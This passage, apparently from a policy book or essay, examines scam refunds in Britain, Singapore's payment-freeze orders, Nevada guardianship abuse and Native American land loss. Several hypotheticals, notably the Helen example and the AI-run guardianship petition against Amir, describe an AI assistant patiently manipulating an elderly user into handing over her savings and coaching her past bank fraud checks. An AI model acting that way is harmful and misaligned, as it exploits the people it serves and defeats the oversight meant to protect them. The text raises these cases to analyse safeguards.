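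Making both banks pay gives each a reason to look for fraud. An American broker who ignores Ruth's hesitation usually loses nothing, but a British bank in the same position may owe her tens of thousands of pounds. The receiving bank also has to be careful about which customers it lets open accounts.

Early results show that refunds became common, but not that fraud fell. In the first nine months, banks returned nearly nine-tenths of the money in cases the rules covered, according to the regulator. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted £257.5 million in losses to this type of fraud in the first half of 2025, 12% more than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell. Many things affect these totals, so the refunds may still have prevented some fraud. They did move much of the loss from victims to banks and, through prices, to other customers.

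A refund leaves the fraudster with the money, so it may not reduce how much property humans as a group lose. If digital minds took £1 billion a year from British customers and human-owned banks refunded all of it, the banks' owners would bear that loss instead.

The scheme also covers only customers who were deceived about who would receive the money or what it was for. Helen, the widow who gave her house to her assistant's company, knew both. If she had given cash instead, a bank that refunded it would be reimbursing a customer who had changed her mind.

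### Police orders in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act 2025 deals with people who refuse to believe a warning. According to the government, victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of the scams reported in the first nine months of 2024. Some kept sending money after the police and their families had told them to stop.

Since 1 July 2025, a police officer who reasonably believes that someone is about to send money to a scammer can order banks to restrict that person's accounts. The power applies to scams conducted mainly by telephone or online, and the order covers transfers, cash withdrawals and credit. It lasts up to 30 days, and the police can renew it five times, for about six months in all. The person can ask for money for living costs and can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The government describes the power as a last resort after persuasion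 has failed.

It is too early to judge the effect from national totals. Scam losses in Singapore had already dropped by about 13% in the first half of 2025, before the Act came into force, so a further fall would not prove that the orders worked. A better test would be to follow the people under orders and count how many sent the money once the restrictions ended, since the police would only have postponed those losses.

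Some members of Singapore's parliament objected that the power was intrusive. The police may freeze the money of a healthy adult who has broken no law, because they think that adult is mistaken. They will sometimes be wrong. A man might really have a fiancée abroad whose mother needs an operation, and a six-month delay could do great harm. Appeals go to the head of the same police force, so no independent judge has to approve the freeze.

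The usual defence of an order to stop a payment is that it serves what the person actually wants. A woman who sends $300,000 to a fiancé wants to help a particular man, and if he doesn't exist, stopping the transfer serves her own aims. The police and the victim disagree about whether he exists, which somebody can check, and the money remains hers throughout. This seems to me a stronger case than the one for guardianship, which may last for years and cover every decision.

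The defence would be much weaker for someone like Helen. Her assistant and the company both exist, and the company will use her house exactly as she expects. An officer who blocked her gift would have to say that she was wrong to want it. A state that gave its police that power could use it against people who leave money to an unpopular church. British courts accept some of the same risk when they undo gifts, but they hear both sides first and usually act because the giver or her heirs have asked.

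### Coaching the customer

Nearly all of these powers start with somebody noticing that something is wrong. According to FinCEN, bank staff noticed that people who came to a branch during a scam were nervous and struggled to give a consistent reason for the payment, and that some were on the phone with a person directing them. When the thief was a relative, staff noticed hesitation, odd conversations between the relative and the victim, and the victim's physical appearance.

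Human criminals already try to avoid this scrutiny. FinCEN found them turning to cash machines, payment apps and other methods that kept bank employees out of the transaction. Those who send a victim to a branch rely heavily on haste. Older people told the FTC that threats of legal action had made them act before they could think or consult anyone. The fraud succeeds only if the victim sends the money before a friend explains the scam, so even a short delay is useful.

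Suppose instead that Helen's assistant is trying to move her £400,000 savings to its company, and can take five years to do it. It would not need to rush or frighten her. She has paid the company £40 a month for years, so the recipient isn't new. The assistant suggests increasing the amount gradually, and the bank's software comes to treat larger payments as normal for her.

When a payment is big enough for a bank clerk to call, Helen is calm. The assistant has told her which questions banks ask and why. She says that nobody told her to keep the payment secret and that she discussed it with her son at Christmas. When the clerk asks whether anyone pressured her, she says the assistant suggested waiting. The clerk calls her son, who confirms all this because he likes the assistant, which has been helping him with his tax return. A hold of 15 business days, or even 55, does little to stop a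 taker who is willing to wait.

Every answer Helen gives in this conversation is true, so neither training bank staff to catch coached liars nor using a lie detector would help. Software that screened her messages would probably do no better than the filters that missed every romance-baiting conversation.

The American rule could still apply in principle, because its definition of exploitation includes getting control of a person's property through undue influence. A broker could therefore hold a payment without finding that anyone had lied. But the broker would have to recognise that a cheerful customer with a supportive son was under undue influence, and the judges in *Allcard* reached their view only after years of delay and two hearings.

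Some evidence would remain even if Helen were coached well, because it doesn't depend on how she feels or what she says. The bank can see that one recipient has received most of her savings, however slowly, and that she got little in return. It could add up payments over ten years instead of judging each one separately. Banks that pooled their records could also notice 5,000 unconnected customers making similar gifts to companies that buy computing power for the same AI system, a pattern no single customer or family could discover.

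A capable digital mind would know about these checks too, and could divide the money among hundreds of companies. Banks would then have to find out who controls each one, which they already struggle to do with human launderers. They would also have to decide whether to block the payments, since five thousand similar gifts might mean manipulation on a large scale or a popular cause. Banks can't tell which from the records alone, so a bank that blocked the payments would overrule at least some people who had made up their own minds.

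## Professional guardians in Clark County, Nevada

Guardianship gives control of a person's money to someone else, who may be a stranger. In Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, a professional guardian named April Parks used it to take over the homes, savings and medical care of old and disabled people. Rachel Aviv made the case widely known in the New Yorker in 2017, and Parks went to prison in 2019.

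### The steps of a guardianship case

The Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Ensuring Trust* (2018) describes the usual procedure in American states. Someone files a petition claiming that an adult cannot manage and asking to become the adult's guardian. The petition names the adult's relatives, and courts generally want a report from a medical professional who has recently examined the adult. Some states appoint a lawyer for the adult, and some courts send a visitor to assess the adult independently. A judge then holds a hearing, which often takes only a few minutes. If the judge finds that the adult lacks capacity, the judge issues an order setting out the guardian's powers. The guardian files an inventory of the adult's belongings and, in most places, a yearly account of the money. The court is supposed to supervise the guardian for as long as the guardianship lasts.

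An adult under a full guardianship order typically can no longer sign contracts, vote, marry, sell a house or refuse medical treatment. The procedure therefore includes several checks: notice, a lawyer, medical evidence, a hearing and regular accounts. Most of these checks failed in the case of Rudy and Rennie North.

### How Parks took over the Norths' lives

In 2013 the Norths were in their mid-70s and living in their own home, with a few hours of help a day and a daughter nearby. Aviv explained in On the Media's *Elderly People, Stripped of Their Rights* how guardians like Parks found clients. Parks advertised to lawyers who worked with the elderly and to rehabilitation centres, to "generate client leads". A social worker might give her the name of a patient who was quarrelsome, skipped his medicine or had stopped paying his bills. This also suited doctors, because they could then deal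 with a guardian instead of a difficult patient.

Nevada did not license private guardians or run its own background checks on them, relying instead on a certificate from a private organisation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress, tested such certificates in *Guardianships* (2010). Its investigators applied for certification in Nevada and three other states under two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the requirements in all four states.

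The court then let Parks use fraudulent medical records as proof that people needed a guardian, according to KTNV's *Guardianship crimes occurred in courtroom*. A court-appointed doctor could have exposed the false records by examining these people. But one overworked judge handled all the county's guardianship cases and had to rely on the petitioner's own documents, as Elizabeth Brickfield, a lawyer who later worked on the reforms, explained in KNPR's *Guardianship System In Nevada Under Scrutiny* (2017).

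Parks could also ask for an order *ex parte*, meaning that the court heard only her side. This procedure is useful in emergencies, such as when a month's notice of a hearing could give a thief time to take a confused man's savings. In Clark County, however, it also meant that people could become wards, the legal term for those under guardianship, without knowing that a case existed. The county did not yet appoint a lawyer for everybody, and the Norths could not hire one to oppose a petition they had never heard of. Aviv found that judges who constantly saw the same guardians had got into the habit of approving their petitions.

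Parks then knocked on the Norths' door with a court order and told them she would call the police if they refused to leave. A guardian can decide where a ward lives, so the threat had legal force. She moved them to an assisted living home in Boulder City. Their daughter, Julie Belshe, discovered they were gone when she came to visit.

A guardian can usually also collect and sell a ward's property. Parks told KTNV that she did "marshal the assets" for safekeeping. According to KNPR's *Guardianship System Still Under Scrutiny* (2019), she and her team inventoried the Norths' home and sold as many of the valuables as they could. An inventory should let a court compare what a ward owned with what is left, but it works poorly when the person selling the goods also writes the list and the owners are in another town. The Norths got out of guardianship after 22 months, with most of their possessions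 and money gone.

### Fees from the ward's own money

A private guardian charges fees to the ward's estate. According to the Associated Press (2018), Parks's business charged wards for taking deposits to the bank in person when it could have used direct deposit, and for delivering court papers that it could have filed online. It charged extra for home visits to deliver holiday gifts. Aviv said Parks would bill two hours for a 15-minute visit. In one case Parks charged an elderly woman $108 for a pair of stretch pants.

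Paying by the hour rewards a guardian for taking on more decisions and keeping them for longer. A guardian who controls only a bank account can charge for paying the ward's bills, while one who also controls the ward's home and medical care can charge for choosing a care home, clearing the house and talking to doctors. The fees stop if the ward recovers, so the guardian, who is best placed to report a recovery to the court, has a reason not to report it. The guardian also has a reason to prefer wards with money. Aviv found that some guardians, particularly in Clark County, seemed to be looking for middle-class and upper-middle-class people.

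Large-scale overcharging can be hard to see in a single account. Parks often had between 50 and 100 wards at a time. If a guardian with 75 wards added ten minutes a week to each one's bill, at $100 an hour, each ward would lose about $17 a week, which a clerk reading that ward's account would probably accept. The guardian would make an extra $65,000 a year. To catch this, the court would have to compare the bills of all 75 wards with the hours the guardian could have worked.

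Clark County's court sometimes failed to notice that guardians had not filed their reports. Kristina Berger spent five years under two private guardians, Jared Shafer and Patience Bristol, and neither filed an annual report, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's 2015 article *Courts, lawmakers working on protection for weakest citizens*. Bristol went to prison for stealing at least $200,000 from four wards, after a bank investigator noticed the thefts, which the court had missed.

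### Complaints that went nowhere

Someone who loses legal capacity also loses most ways of complaining. A ward who cannot sign a contract cannot easily hire a lawyer, and the guardian controls the money that would pay for one. The guardian may also control who visits. Herman Mesloh, a blind man who became Parks's ward after surgery, said he was kept from his wife for six months. If a ward insists that nothing is wrong with him, a judge who has already found him incapable may take this as further proof of confusion.

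Relatives could object, but Aviv found that court records often portrayed them as wanting the money for themselves. Guardians could use the ward's money to fight the family in court. Terry Williams, a local campaigner, tried for years to report guardians for fraud, and said police officers told her in 2006 that it was "not a police matter".

One heir did get a hearing. Parks was Waveney Nedd's temporary guardian for two months in 2012, until Nedd died. When Parks submitted her final account, Nedd's son Carlos objected that Parks had misused his mother's money and neglected her care. The court's guardianship commissioner, Jon Norheim, heard the dispute about two days later. He found no fault with Parks and recommended releasing her from liability, and a judge approved the recommendation.

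Carlos Nedd later sued. In *Motion to Dismiss or in the Alternative for Summary Judgment*, Parks's lawyers, Drizin and Berman (2015), argued that he was too late because he had not challenged the court's approval of the account at the time. They cited a Nevada statute that made an approved account conclusive against heirs. The statute had an exception for wards who recovered their capacity and asked for the account to be examined, but Waveney Nedd was dead. The motion is only one side's argument, so it doesn't settle whether the son's accusations were true. It shows how a guardian could use the court's approval of an account, which should protect the ward, as a defence against the ward's family.

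### The prosecution

Local reporters exposed the system in 2015, and the state set up a task force to investigate. In March 2017 a grand jury indicted Parks on 212 felony counts. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Grand jury indicts Nevada guardian on more than 200 charges*, prosecutors accused her and her business partner, Mark Simmons, of stealing about $559,000 from 150 people between 2011 and 2016. Most of the victims had died by then. A second indictment in 2018 accused Parks, Simmons and two others of taking $708,171 from Jerome and Beverley Flaherty and their estate. The Boulder City Review reported that the Flahertys had both died in 2011.

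Parks pleaded to charges of exploitation, theft and perjury in November 2018, without going to trial. In January 2019 a judge sentenced her to 16 to 40 years in prison. Simmons got 7 to 18 years, and Parks's husband, Gary Neal Taylor, got 2 to 5. The judge also ordered the three to repay almost $560,000, according to the Las Vegas Sun. Parks told the court that she "never intended harm" and that things had got ahead of her, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Ex-Nevada guardian to serve up to 40 years behind bars* (2019). Her lawyer, Noel Palmer Simpson, pleaded guilty to exploitation and agreed to disbarment.

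The sum in the first indictment comes to about $3,700 per victim. For the Norths it was only $1,300, all of it overbilling, whereas Rudy North said the guardianship had cost him more than $1 million. His estimate may be too high, but the sale of a couple's belongings, two years of care they did not want and the fees for arranging it all could easily cost far more than $1,300. Prosecutors can charge a guardian for lying about her hours much more easily than for spending that a judge has authorised, even if the ward never needed a guardian.

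A digital mind could avoid the charges that Parks faced. Of her 212 counts, 132 were for perjury or filing false documents. If the digital mind were superhumanly persuasive, it could look for owners who really had done badly on a memory test, convince an honest doctor that they were in danger, and then file accurate accounts. It could charge only the permitted fee and still control the property for decades.

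### How common abuse is

Nobody knows how many guardians steal. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office found hundreds of allegations of abuse, neglect and exploitation by guardians since 1990, in 45 states and the District of Columbia. It then examined 20 closed cases in which a court or agency had found the guardian guilty or liable. These guardians had taken $5.4 million from 158 people, an average of about $34,000 per victim. One of them, a former taxi driver in Missouri, embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease, whom county workers found living in the guardian's filthy basement.

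GAO chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they cannot show how often guardians steal. They are more useful for showing how courts fail. In 12 of the 20 cases, the court did not supervise the guardian properly after appointment, and in six it had not screened the guardian adequately beforehand. In *Elder Abuse* (2016), GAO concluded that the extent of abuse was still unknown.

Researchers have no reliable count of guardianships. The National Center for State Courts estimated in 2016 that 1.3 million adult cases were open and that courts were overseeing about $50 billion in assets. According to *Literature Review of Guardianship Abuse and Fraud* (Teaster, Wood and colleagues, 2022), the center based its earlier estimate of 1.5 million on just four states and warned that the true number could be below 1 million or above 3 million. Teaster and colleagues reviewed government reports,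 court cases, research and more than a decade of news coverage for the Justice Department, and found no reliable estimate of how common abuse is.

The most informative evidence comes from Texas, where three state employees reviewed more than 27,000 guardianships in 27 counties and found that 43% did not comply with the reporting rules. In most of those cases the guardian was a relative or friend, and a missing report may mean only that the guardian forgot the paperwork. But the reviewers also regularly found unauthorised withdrawals and gifts. The project cost $250,000, or about $9 a case, which suggests that basic checks are cheap compared with the sums at stake.

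### The case for guardians

The Senate committee describes most guardians as selfless and dedicated, and AARP's *Adult Guardianship* also says that most do their job properly. Both are probably right, but there is too little data to calculate the proportion. More than 8,000 people in Clark County had guardians in 2015, and in most cases the guardian was a relative or friend.

Even if abuse were fairly common, guardianship would be hard to do without. A woman with advanced dementia and no family still needs somebody to pay for her care and stop a neighbour from emptying her account. Norheim argued that Clark County needed private guardians only because its public guardian's office was underfunded. When Parks left Nevada in 2016, she abandoned dozens of wards, and the public guardian had to take over their care. Some of them may never have needed a guardian, but others could not simply have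 gone home.

Professional guardians also warned against heavy regulation. One told Nevada's legislators that a bill requiring annual licences and regular audits would probably put private guardians out of business. If she was right, some people with no relatives would have had to rely on an already understaffed public office.

### Reforms and their results

Nevada's Supreme Court set up a reform commission in 2015, and most of its proposals became law or court rules. Anyone facing guardianship now gets a lawyer unless they hire their own. They must also attend court, and their relatives must receive notice. Under a bill of rights, wards keep every right the court has not specifically given to someone else. The number of courts hearing these cases rose from one to three, and a new compliance office hired an investigator and a forensic financial specialist. People can also file a document naming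 the guardian they would want.

Lawyers seem to have made a difference quickly. The ABA Journal's *Legal aid group adds representation for people facing guardianships* reports that Christine Miller, hired for this work by a Las Vegas legal aid centre, found evidence of overbilling by guardians after the centre had handled only 37 guardianship cases. Jim Berchtold, a lawyer who sat on the commission, thought in 2019 that professional guardians were unlikely to get away with such crimes again, but that family guardians still received little training or oversight. Belshe thought the reforms had not gone far enough. It is difficult to say who was right without figures for losses before and after the changes.

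The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for American states, produced a new guardianship act in 2017. It tells courts to prefer less restrictive arrangements where these would meet the person's needs. A judge might block one suspicious sale, for example, or let a guardian manage a man's investments while he still decides where to live. By late 2018 only Maine had adopted the new act. Most states already had laws requiring courts to consider such alternatives, but according to the National Council on Disability, courts often did little to enforce them. A determined judge can do a good deal without a new law. Tom Berry, a former probate judge in Maine, told the Senate committee that he granted no full guardianships in at least his last five years on the bench. (Supported decision-making, which can replace guardianship altogether, has its own section below.)

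Florida relies partly on a state office to oversee professional guardians, but auditors have repeatedly criticised the office's work. Regulators, like courts, can fall behind on their cases. Guardianship remains on Congress's agenda. In July 2025, Voskuhl (2025), speaking for AARP, told the Senate committee about state reforms that other states could copy.

### Capacity measured against digital minds

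All these reforms depend on courts being able to tell who needs a guardian. The usual test of capacity is based on ordinary human abilities, and doctors often score memory and reasoning tests by comparing a patient with other people of the same age. If the comparison group included a thousand more capable digital minds for every human, the smartest person alive would rank in the bottom 0.1%.

Courts could come to make that comparison without any legislature openly adopting it. Under the 2017 act, a court can put someone else in charge of an adult's property if the adult cannot manage it, even with technological help, because of a limited ability to evaluate information or make decisions. The appointment must also be necessary, for instance to prevent the property from being significantly dissipated. These conditions are sensible today. But the act doesn't define how limited the ability must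 be, and a judge's idea of normal could shift as digital minds took over more of the economy.

In a hypothetical example, Amir's wealth falls from 1,000 to about 237 over five rounds of selling land to a better-informed buyer, although he understands every contract and passes every memory test. A guardianship company run by a digital mind then asks a court for control of his land. It shows the judge his losses, points out that he never noticed them, and offers to stop them for a fee of 1% a year. If each round lasted a year, Amir would have had about 951 left under the company's management.

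The company's figures are correct, and a kind judge might well agree. But Amir could no longer sell a plot to help his daughter or dismiss the company if it raised its fee. He would have to trust the court to supervise a guardian whose investment decisions it could not follow. The buyer and the guardian might also have the same goals, in which case the buyer would have created the losses that the guardian used as evidence.

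There is good reason to doubt that courts would go this far, because the law lets competent adults make bad bargains. Professional investors have long known more about investing than most people, yet judges don't take people's savings away because an expert would manage them better. If judges keep to that principle, digital minds could become arbitrarily clever without making any human legally incapable.

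Clark County shows how the principle could weaken in practice. Parks gained control of the Norths without any change to the legal definition of incapacity, because the court accepted the documents it was given and rarely heard from the other side. In Amir's case the documents would be accurate, and a lawyer who opposed the petition would have to argue that he should be free to go on losing money.

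Legislators could help by making the standard absolute. The test could be whether the owner understands, with help, what he is selling and how he will live afterwards, and the statute could forbid any comparison with what a more capable manager would have earned. Amir would keep his land under such a rule but would remain exposed to the buyer. The law could deal with that danger by restricting the buyer or giving Amir a better adviser, without declaring him incapable.

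Legislators could also bar anyone who profits from a guardianship from petitioning for one, and pay guardians from public funds. But a superhuman persuader might get a worried son to file the petition instead, and a salaried guardian could still favour the buyer. A standard of competence that ordinary adults pass seems the hardest safeguard to evade, because a petitioner would have to show that something was wrong with the particular owner. American officials once judged the competence of Native American landowners partly by ancestry, without requiring such individual proof.

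## Guardians, competency findings and land sales in Indian Country, 1887 to 1934

Between 1887 and 1934, Native Americans lost most of the land they still owned, nearly all of it through statutes, deeds and court orders. Federal officials declared thousands of landowners competent, often against their wishes, which allowed their farms to be taxed and sold. In Oklahoma, county judges appointed guardians for owners of oil wealth who were children or supposedly incompetent.

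### Land by debt, purchase and treaty

The idea of getting Native land without fighting for it was much older. In a private letter to a territorial governor on 27 February 1803, published as *President Thomas Jefferson to William Henry Harrison*, Jefferson described a plan to open more government trading houses and sell goods at cost, so that private traders, who needed a profit, would give up. He wrote that he would be "glad to see the good & influential individuals among them run in debt", because people who owed more than they could pay became willing to settle with land.

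Every purchase under this plan could be fair. A family could buy cloth and a plough for less than any private trader charged and still end up in debt to the government. The land that settled the debt belonged to the whole tribe, including people who had bought nothing. Jefferson also had force in reserve, and told Harrison that the United States had "only to shut our hand to crush them".

The law professor Stuart Banner argues in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005) that nearly the whole country changed hands through transfers that ranged between contract and conquest, and that became more coercive as the balance of power shifted. Oberly's (2006) review sets out the book's three legal periods. Until 1763, English law treated Native people as full owners who could sell their land by contract. After that, only the Crown, and later the United States, could buy it, and only from a tribe.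 From 1823, American law recognised only a Native right to occupy the land.

Banner thinks the change of 1763 weakened Native sellers because settlers now got their titles from the government and had no reason to care whether Native titles were good. It also left each tribe with only one lawful buyer, so rival bidders could not push up the price.

Foner (2006) objects that Banner plays down violence. The government bought most of Ohio by a treaty it made after defeating the tribes at Fallen Timbers in 1794, and Foner regards such purchases as conquest in legal form. By 1887 the wars were nearly over, and officials increasingly dealt with individual owners.

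### How allotment worked

The U.S. Congress passed the Dawes Act in February 1887. It allowed the president to divide a tribe's commonly owned reservation into private plots, a process called allotment. The head of a family got 160 acres, a single adult 80 and a child 40. The United States held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner paid no tax on the plot and could not sell or mortgage it. The owner would then receive a "fee patent", a deed of full ownership. The government could buy the "surplus" land left after everyone had a plot, or open it to settlers.

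Some supporters wanted only the surplus land, but many sincerely hoped to help. According to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*, they reasoned that people with their own farms would adopt white ways and no longer need government supervision.

Congress soon began to cut the 25 years short. It let heirs sell inherited plots from 1902 and passed the Burke Act in 1906. The act, printed in the Weekly Chemawa American (1906) that June, let the interior secretary issue a fee patent at any time to an owner he thought "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". The patent ended the restrictions on sale, mortgage and taxation.

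The case for this power was reasonable. A woman who ran a good farm had as strong a claim to sell it as her white neighbour did. The Commissioner of Indian Affairs pointed out that a self-reliant owner had previously needed a special act of Congress to escape "the shackles of wardship", and that such acts attracted graft and blackmail.

### Competence by registered mail

Franklin Lane, who became interior secretary in 1913, wanted to find competent owners instead of waiting for them to apply. He sent out a commission in 1915, and others followed. *Competency Commissions and Indian Land Policy, 1913-1920* (McDonnell, 1981) describes how the commissioners studied a list of a reservation's residents, questioned them, visited their homes and judged them mainly on literacy and self-sufficiency. One commissioner, John Wise, spent 15 to 30 minutes on an ordinary case and occasionally heard 20 or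 more in a day. The Indian Office kept no record of what happened to the owners afterwards.

Lane also devised a ceremony for handing over the patents. Each new owner stepped out of a tepee, shot an arrow, put his hands on a plough and received a purse to remind him to save. When Lane arrived for the first ceremony, on the Yankton reservation in South Dakota in May 1916, he found that many of the owners had already agreed to sell their land. He withdrew 25 names and gave patents to about 200 other people.

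Many owners refused to apply. Lane told a commissioner that these were "the very ones we should be sure to get". If an owner would not accept a patent, the local superintendent was to send it by registered mail and tell the tax collector.

Allen Patawa, who had one of the best farms on the Umatilla reservation in Oregon, begged Lane not to issue him a fee patent. He wrote that with one he "might take a notion to sell", and would then lose both the land and the money. Leo Sampson, a government interpreter, made a similar plea, adding that his neighbours had seen the danger he and Patawa were in and decided it was better to remain incompetent. Lane replied that the commission had found both men competent, and refused to intervene.

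Patawa showed considerable foresight in wanting to keep a rule that protected him from a decision he might later make. If Lane had taken Patawa's competence seriously, he would have let him choose whether to keep the restriction.

In 1917 the commissioner of Indian affairs, Cato Sells, ordered that able-bodied adults of less than half Indian blood receive full control of their property, while those with half or more had to be found competent individually.

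Once an owner had a fee patent, the county could tax the land and seize it if he didn't pay. He could also lose it by defaulting on a mortgage, or sell it to a buyer, who was often already waiting. The historian Christine Bolt, in a book excerpted in Perlego's *Dawes Act*, reports that nearly half of all allotments passed into fee patents between 1900 and 1934, and that owners sold most of these or forfeited them for unpaid taxes.

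nativeland.info's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* gives figures from Axel Johnson, superintendent of the Omaha reservation. He reckoned that 13% of people with patents used their land productively, 7% had sold it and used the money wisely, and 80% had little or nothing to show for it. Johnson was applying his own idea of wise spending, but the share who had kept a working farm was plainly small.

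Reports like these alarmed John Barton Payne, who replaced Lane in February 1920. He rejected many of the commissions' recommendations, often granted a patent for only part of an owner's land, and abolished the commissions that November.

### Where the acres went

Banner puts the total loss between 1887 and 1934 at 86 million acres out of 138 million, while Bolt puts the loss at 91 million. The table combines Banner's total with acreages that nativeland.info takes largely from a 1935 federal report. The last row is what remains of Banner's total after subtracting the other rows.

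| How the land left Native ownership | Million acres |
|---|---|
| Surplus that tribes ceded after allotment | 38 |
| Surplus that the government opened to homesteaders | 22 |
| Inherited plots sold under federal supervision | 2.4 |
| Other plots sold under federal supervision | 1.3 |
| Other losses, mainly of individual plots after restrictions ended | about 22 |
| Total | 86 |

About 70% of the land lost was surplus land, which the government obtained or opened without asking whether any particular owner could manage it. Individual plots made up roughly 26 million acres of the loss.

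The patents of Lane's time covered only a small part of that. McDonnell counts about 20,000 patents under Lane and Sells, covering more than a million acres. Even if each had covered 160 acres, the total would have been 3.2 million acres, or 12% of the loss from individual plots. Some owners had also asked for their patents.

### Children with oil wells

The Burke Act did not apply in Indian Territory, the eastern half of what became Oklahoma in 1907. Congress divided the land of the Five Tribes who lived there (the Cherokee, Choctaw, Chickasaw, Creek and Seminole) under separate laws. Children also received plots, some of which turned out to have oil beneath them.

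Under the U.S. Congress' *Act of May 27, 1908*, an owner's freedom to sell land depended on the ancestry recorded on the tribal rolls. The act lifted all restrictions on sale for owners of less than half Indian blood. For those of at least half but less than three-quarters, restrictions remained only on a homestead, and for those of three-quarters or more, they remained on all land. The act also placed children and their property under Oklahoma's county courts. A judge could appoint a guardian, who could lease or sell a child's land with the judge's approval and take fees from the proceeds.

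The judges had to win elections. According to a contemporary explanation quoted in Verified News Network's *Death of 7-year-old Ledcie Stechi highlights the injustice of the guardianship system*, a judge promised guardianships to people whose support he needed, and then could not remove them for incompetence because he needed their support again at the next election. Warren Moorehead, an investigator quoted in Verified News Network's *Native rights advocates sounded the alarm on dying children*, thought little would change because bankers and storekeepers were also making money.

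The explanation comes from *Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians*, a 1924 report by the Yankton writer Gertrude Bonnin (better known as Zitkala-Sa), Charles Fabens and Matthew Sniffen. They investigated for five weeks in late 1923, according to the Broken Arrow Sentinel's *Investigation reveals dark depths of Indigenous probate crime coverup*.

Zitkala-Sa told the story of Ledcie Stechi, a Choctaw girl who inherited 20 acres of oil land and lived in a shack with her grandmother. In 1921 a bank owner, Jordan Whiteman, became her guardian after his lawyer helped get her uncle to resign as guardian. Whiteman allowed the two of them $15 a month in credit at a shop about two and a half miles away, and the grandmother walked there and back. The next year he tried to sell ten acres of the land, appraised at $90,000, for $2,000. The sale failed, and Ledcie's allowance rose to $200 a month, but her living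 conditions did not improve.

By April 1923 she was malnourished, had malaria and weighed about 47 pounds. She recovered under treatment, and a federal employee placed her in a boarding school, but Whiteman demanded her back. She died that August. Her grandmother believed she had been poisoned and asked for an examination of the body. Whiteman refused, so nobody established whether the grandmother was right. The court then appointed a guardian for the grandmother, the only heir, over her strong protests.

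Other guardians lent their wards' money to people they knew. In one case from Ardmore, the borrowers of a girl's money included a local lawyer and a man rumoured to be broke. The second man signed a plain note for $2,500 and later went bankrupt. A government probate attorney estimated that the girl's estate had taken in about $150,000 and that she had received less than $15,000. Lawyers also profited from land sales. They usually charged $10 to $25 for the papers needed to sell a dead relative's land, but an informant told Zitkala-Sa that Native sellers generally paid 10% of the price.

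Zitkala-Sa chose her cases to support her campaign for federal control, so they cannot show how common such thefts were. Federal records suggest that bad guardianship was widespread. In one year in the 1910s, government attorneys issued 4,470 citations to delinquent guardians in eastern Oklahoma, and 1,762 of those guardians no longer held their posts by the end of that year.

The historian Angie Debo later studied the records of the Five Tribes for *And Still the Waters Run*. She concluded that their members had lost almost everything within a generation, and found that dealers in Indian land openly called themselves "grafters". The book named powerful people in Oklahoma, and the University of Oklahoma Press withdrew from publishing it. Princeton University Press published it in 1940.

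The House held hearings on the 1924 report that winter, recorded in the House Committee on Indian Affairs' *Investigation of the administration of Indian affairs in the state of Oklahoma* (1924). At about the same time, in *Wright v. Lamb*, Oklahoma's highest court considered limits on the county courts' power over wards' estates. It reasoned that Congress must have had "full faith in the integrity of our county courts" and in the guardians they would appoint.

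### Osage headrights

Under a law of 1906, the Osage of northern Oklahoma divided the surface of their reservation but kept the oil and gas in common. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll got an equal share of the income, called a headright. By 1923 the oil brought in an average of a million dollars a month. An Osage generally could not sell a headright, so anyone else who wanted the income had to control the owner or become the owner's heir.

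County judges appointed guardians for Osage adults who had no federal certificate of competency. In practice, whether someone got a guardian depended on blood quantum, the fraction of their ancestry that officials recorded as Native. Full-blooded Osage nearly always got one, and people of mostly white ancestry rarely did. From 1921, Congress also limited adults without a certificate to $1,000 of their own income every three months.

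In November 1923 Zitkala-Sa attended a hearing about Martha Axe Roberts, a Shawnee woman who had inherited one and a half headrights from her Osage husband. Roberts said that her guardian, L. T. Hill, made her shop at his own store and sold her blankets with holes in them at full price. He told her she had no money for a sewing machine, but used her funds to buy her an expensive Packard car. Hill, whose father-in-law sold petrol, then submitted a bill of $2,750 for eight months' petrol. At 25 cents a gallon and ten miles to the gallon, $2,750 would buy enough to drive about 450 miles a day.

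Judge Sturgill, who had appointed Hill, approved the bill. By the hearing, he had left the bench and was Hill's lawyer. The court heard that Roberts was crazy and had no sense of the value of money, refused most of the evidence in her favour and dismissed her case within half an hour. Zitkala-Sa then met Roberts and found her sane and very intelligent. A local bank cashier also thought well of her.

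Some guardians traded with their wards through relatives. A former county judge was guardian to a blind Osage man named Gratomesahe. The guardian transferred a $2,400 property to his own sister-in-law for $1, and she sold it to Gratomesahe for $4,800. Zitkala-Sa thought it would sell for no more than $500.

Some people used murder to inherit Osage property. Ernest Burkhart, nephew of the rancher William Hale, had married Mollie Kyle, an Osage woman. Hale's accomplices shot her sister Anna Brown in 1921 and blew up the home of another sister, Rita Smith, in 1923. The plan was for Mollie to inherit her family's headrights and for Burkhart to inherit them from her. Burkhart pleaded guilty in 1926, and in 1929 a jury convicted Hale of arranging the murder of Henry Roan, an Osage man whose life Hale had insured.

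In February 1925 Congress allowed only heirs of Indian blood to inherit restricted land, money or mineral shares from an Osage of half or more Indian blood. It also barred people convicted of killing an Osage from inheriting from their victim. These rules reduced the reward for killing Osage owners without changing the owners' legal capacity. But the ancestry rule exempted existing marriages, so it did not protect Mollie from her husband.

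### Opposite findings, similar losses

Under a law that the U.S. Congress passed in 1910, when the owner of a trust plot died without a will, the interior secretary decided whether the heirs were competent. If he found them all competent, they received a fee patent and could sell the land. If he found one or more incompetent, he could "in his discretion, cause such lands to be sold". Either finding could lead to a white farmer getting the land.

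One explanation is that the people who stood to gain controlled the findings. A buyer of farmland needed an owner who could sign a deed, so he benefited when officials found owners competent. Someone who wanted income from a headright could not buy the headright, so he benefited when a court found its owner incompetent and appointed him guardian. The findings broadly followed this pattern.

A young owner could be in danger with or without a guardian. Millie Naharkey, a Native girl from Tulsa County, had land worth $150,000. Federal prosecutors said that in 1922 oil company employees took her out of the state just as she came of age, plied her with liquor, kept her from contacting her former guardian and had her sign the land over for $1,000. The company had to wait until then because she could not sign a valid deed as a minor.

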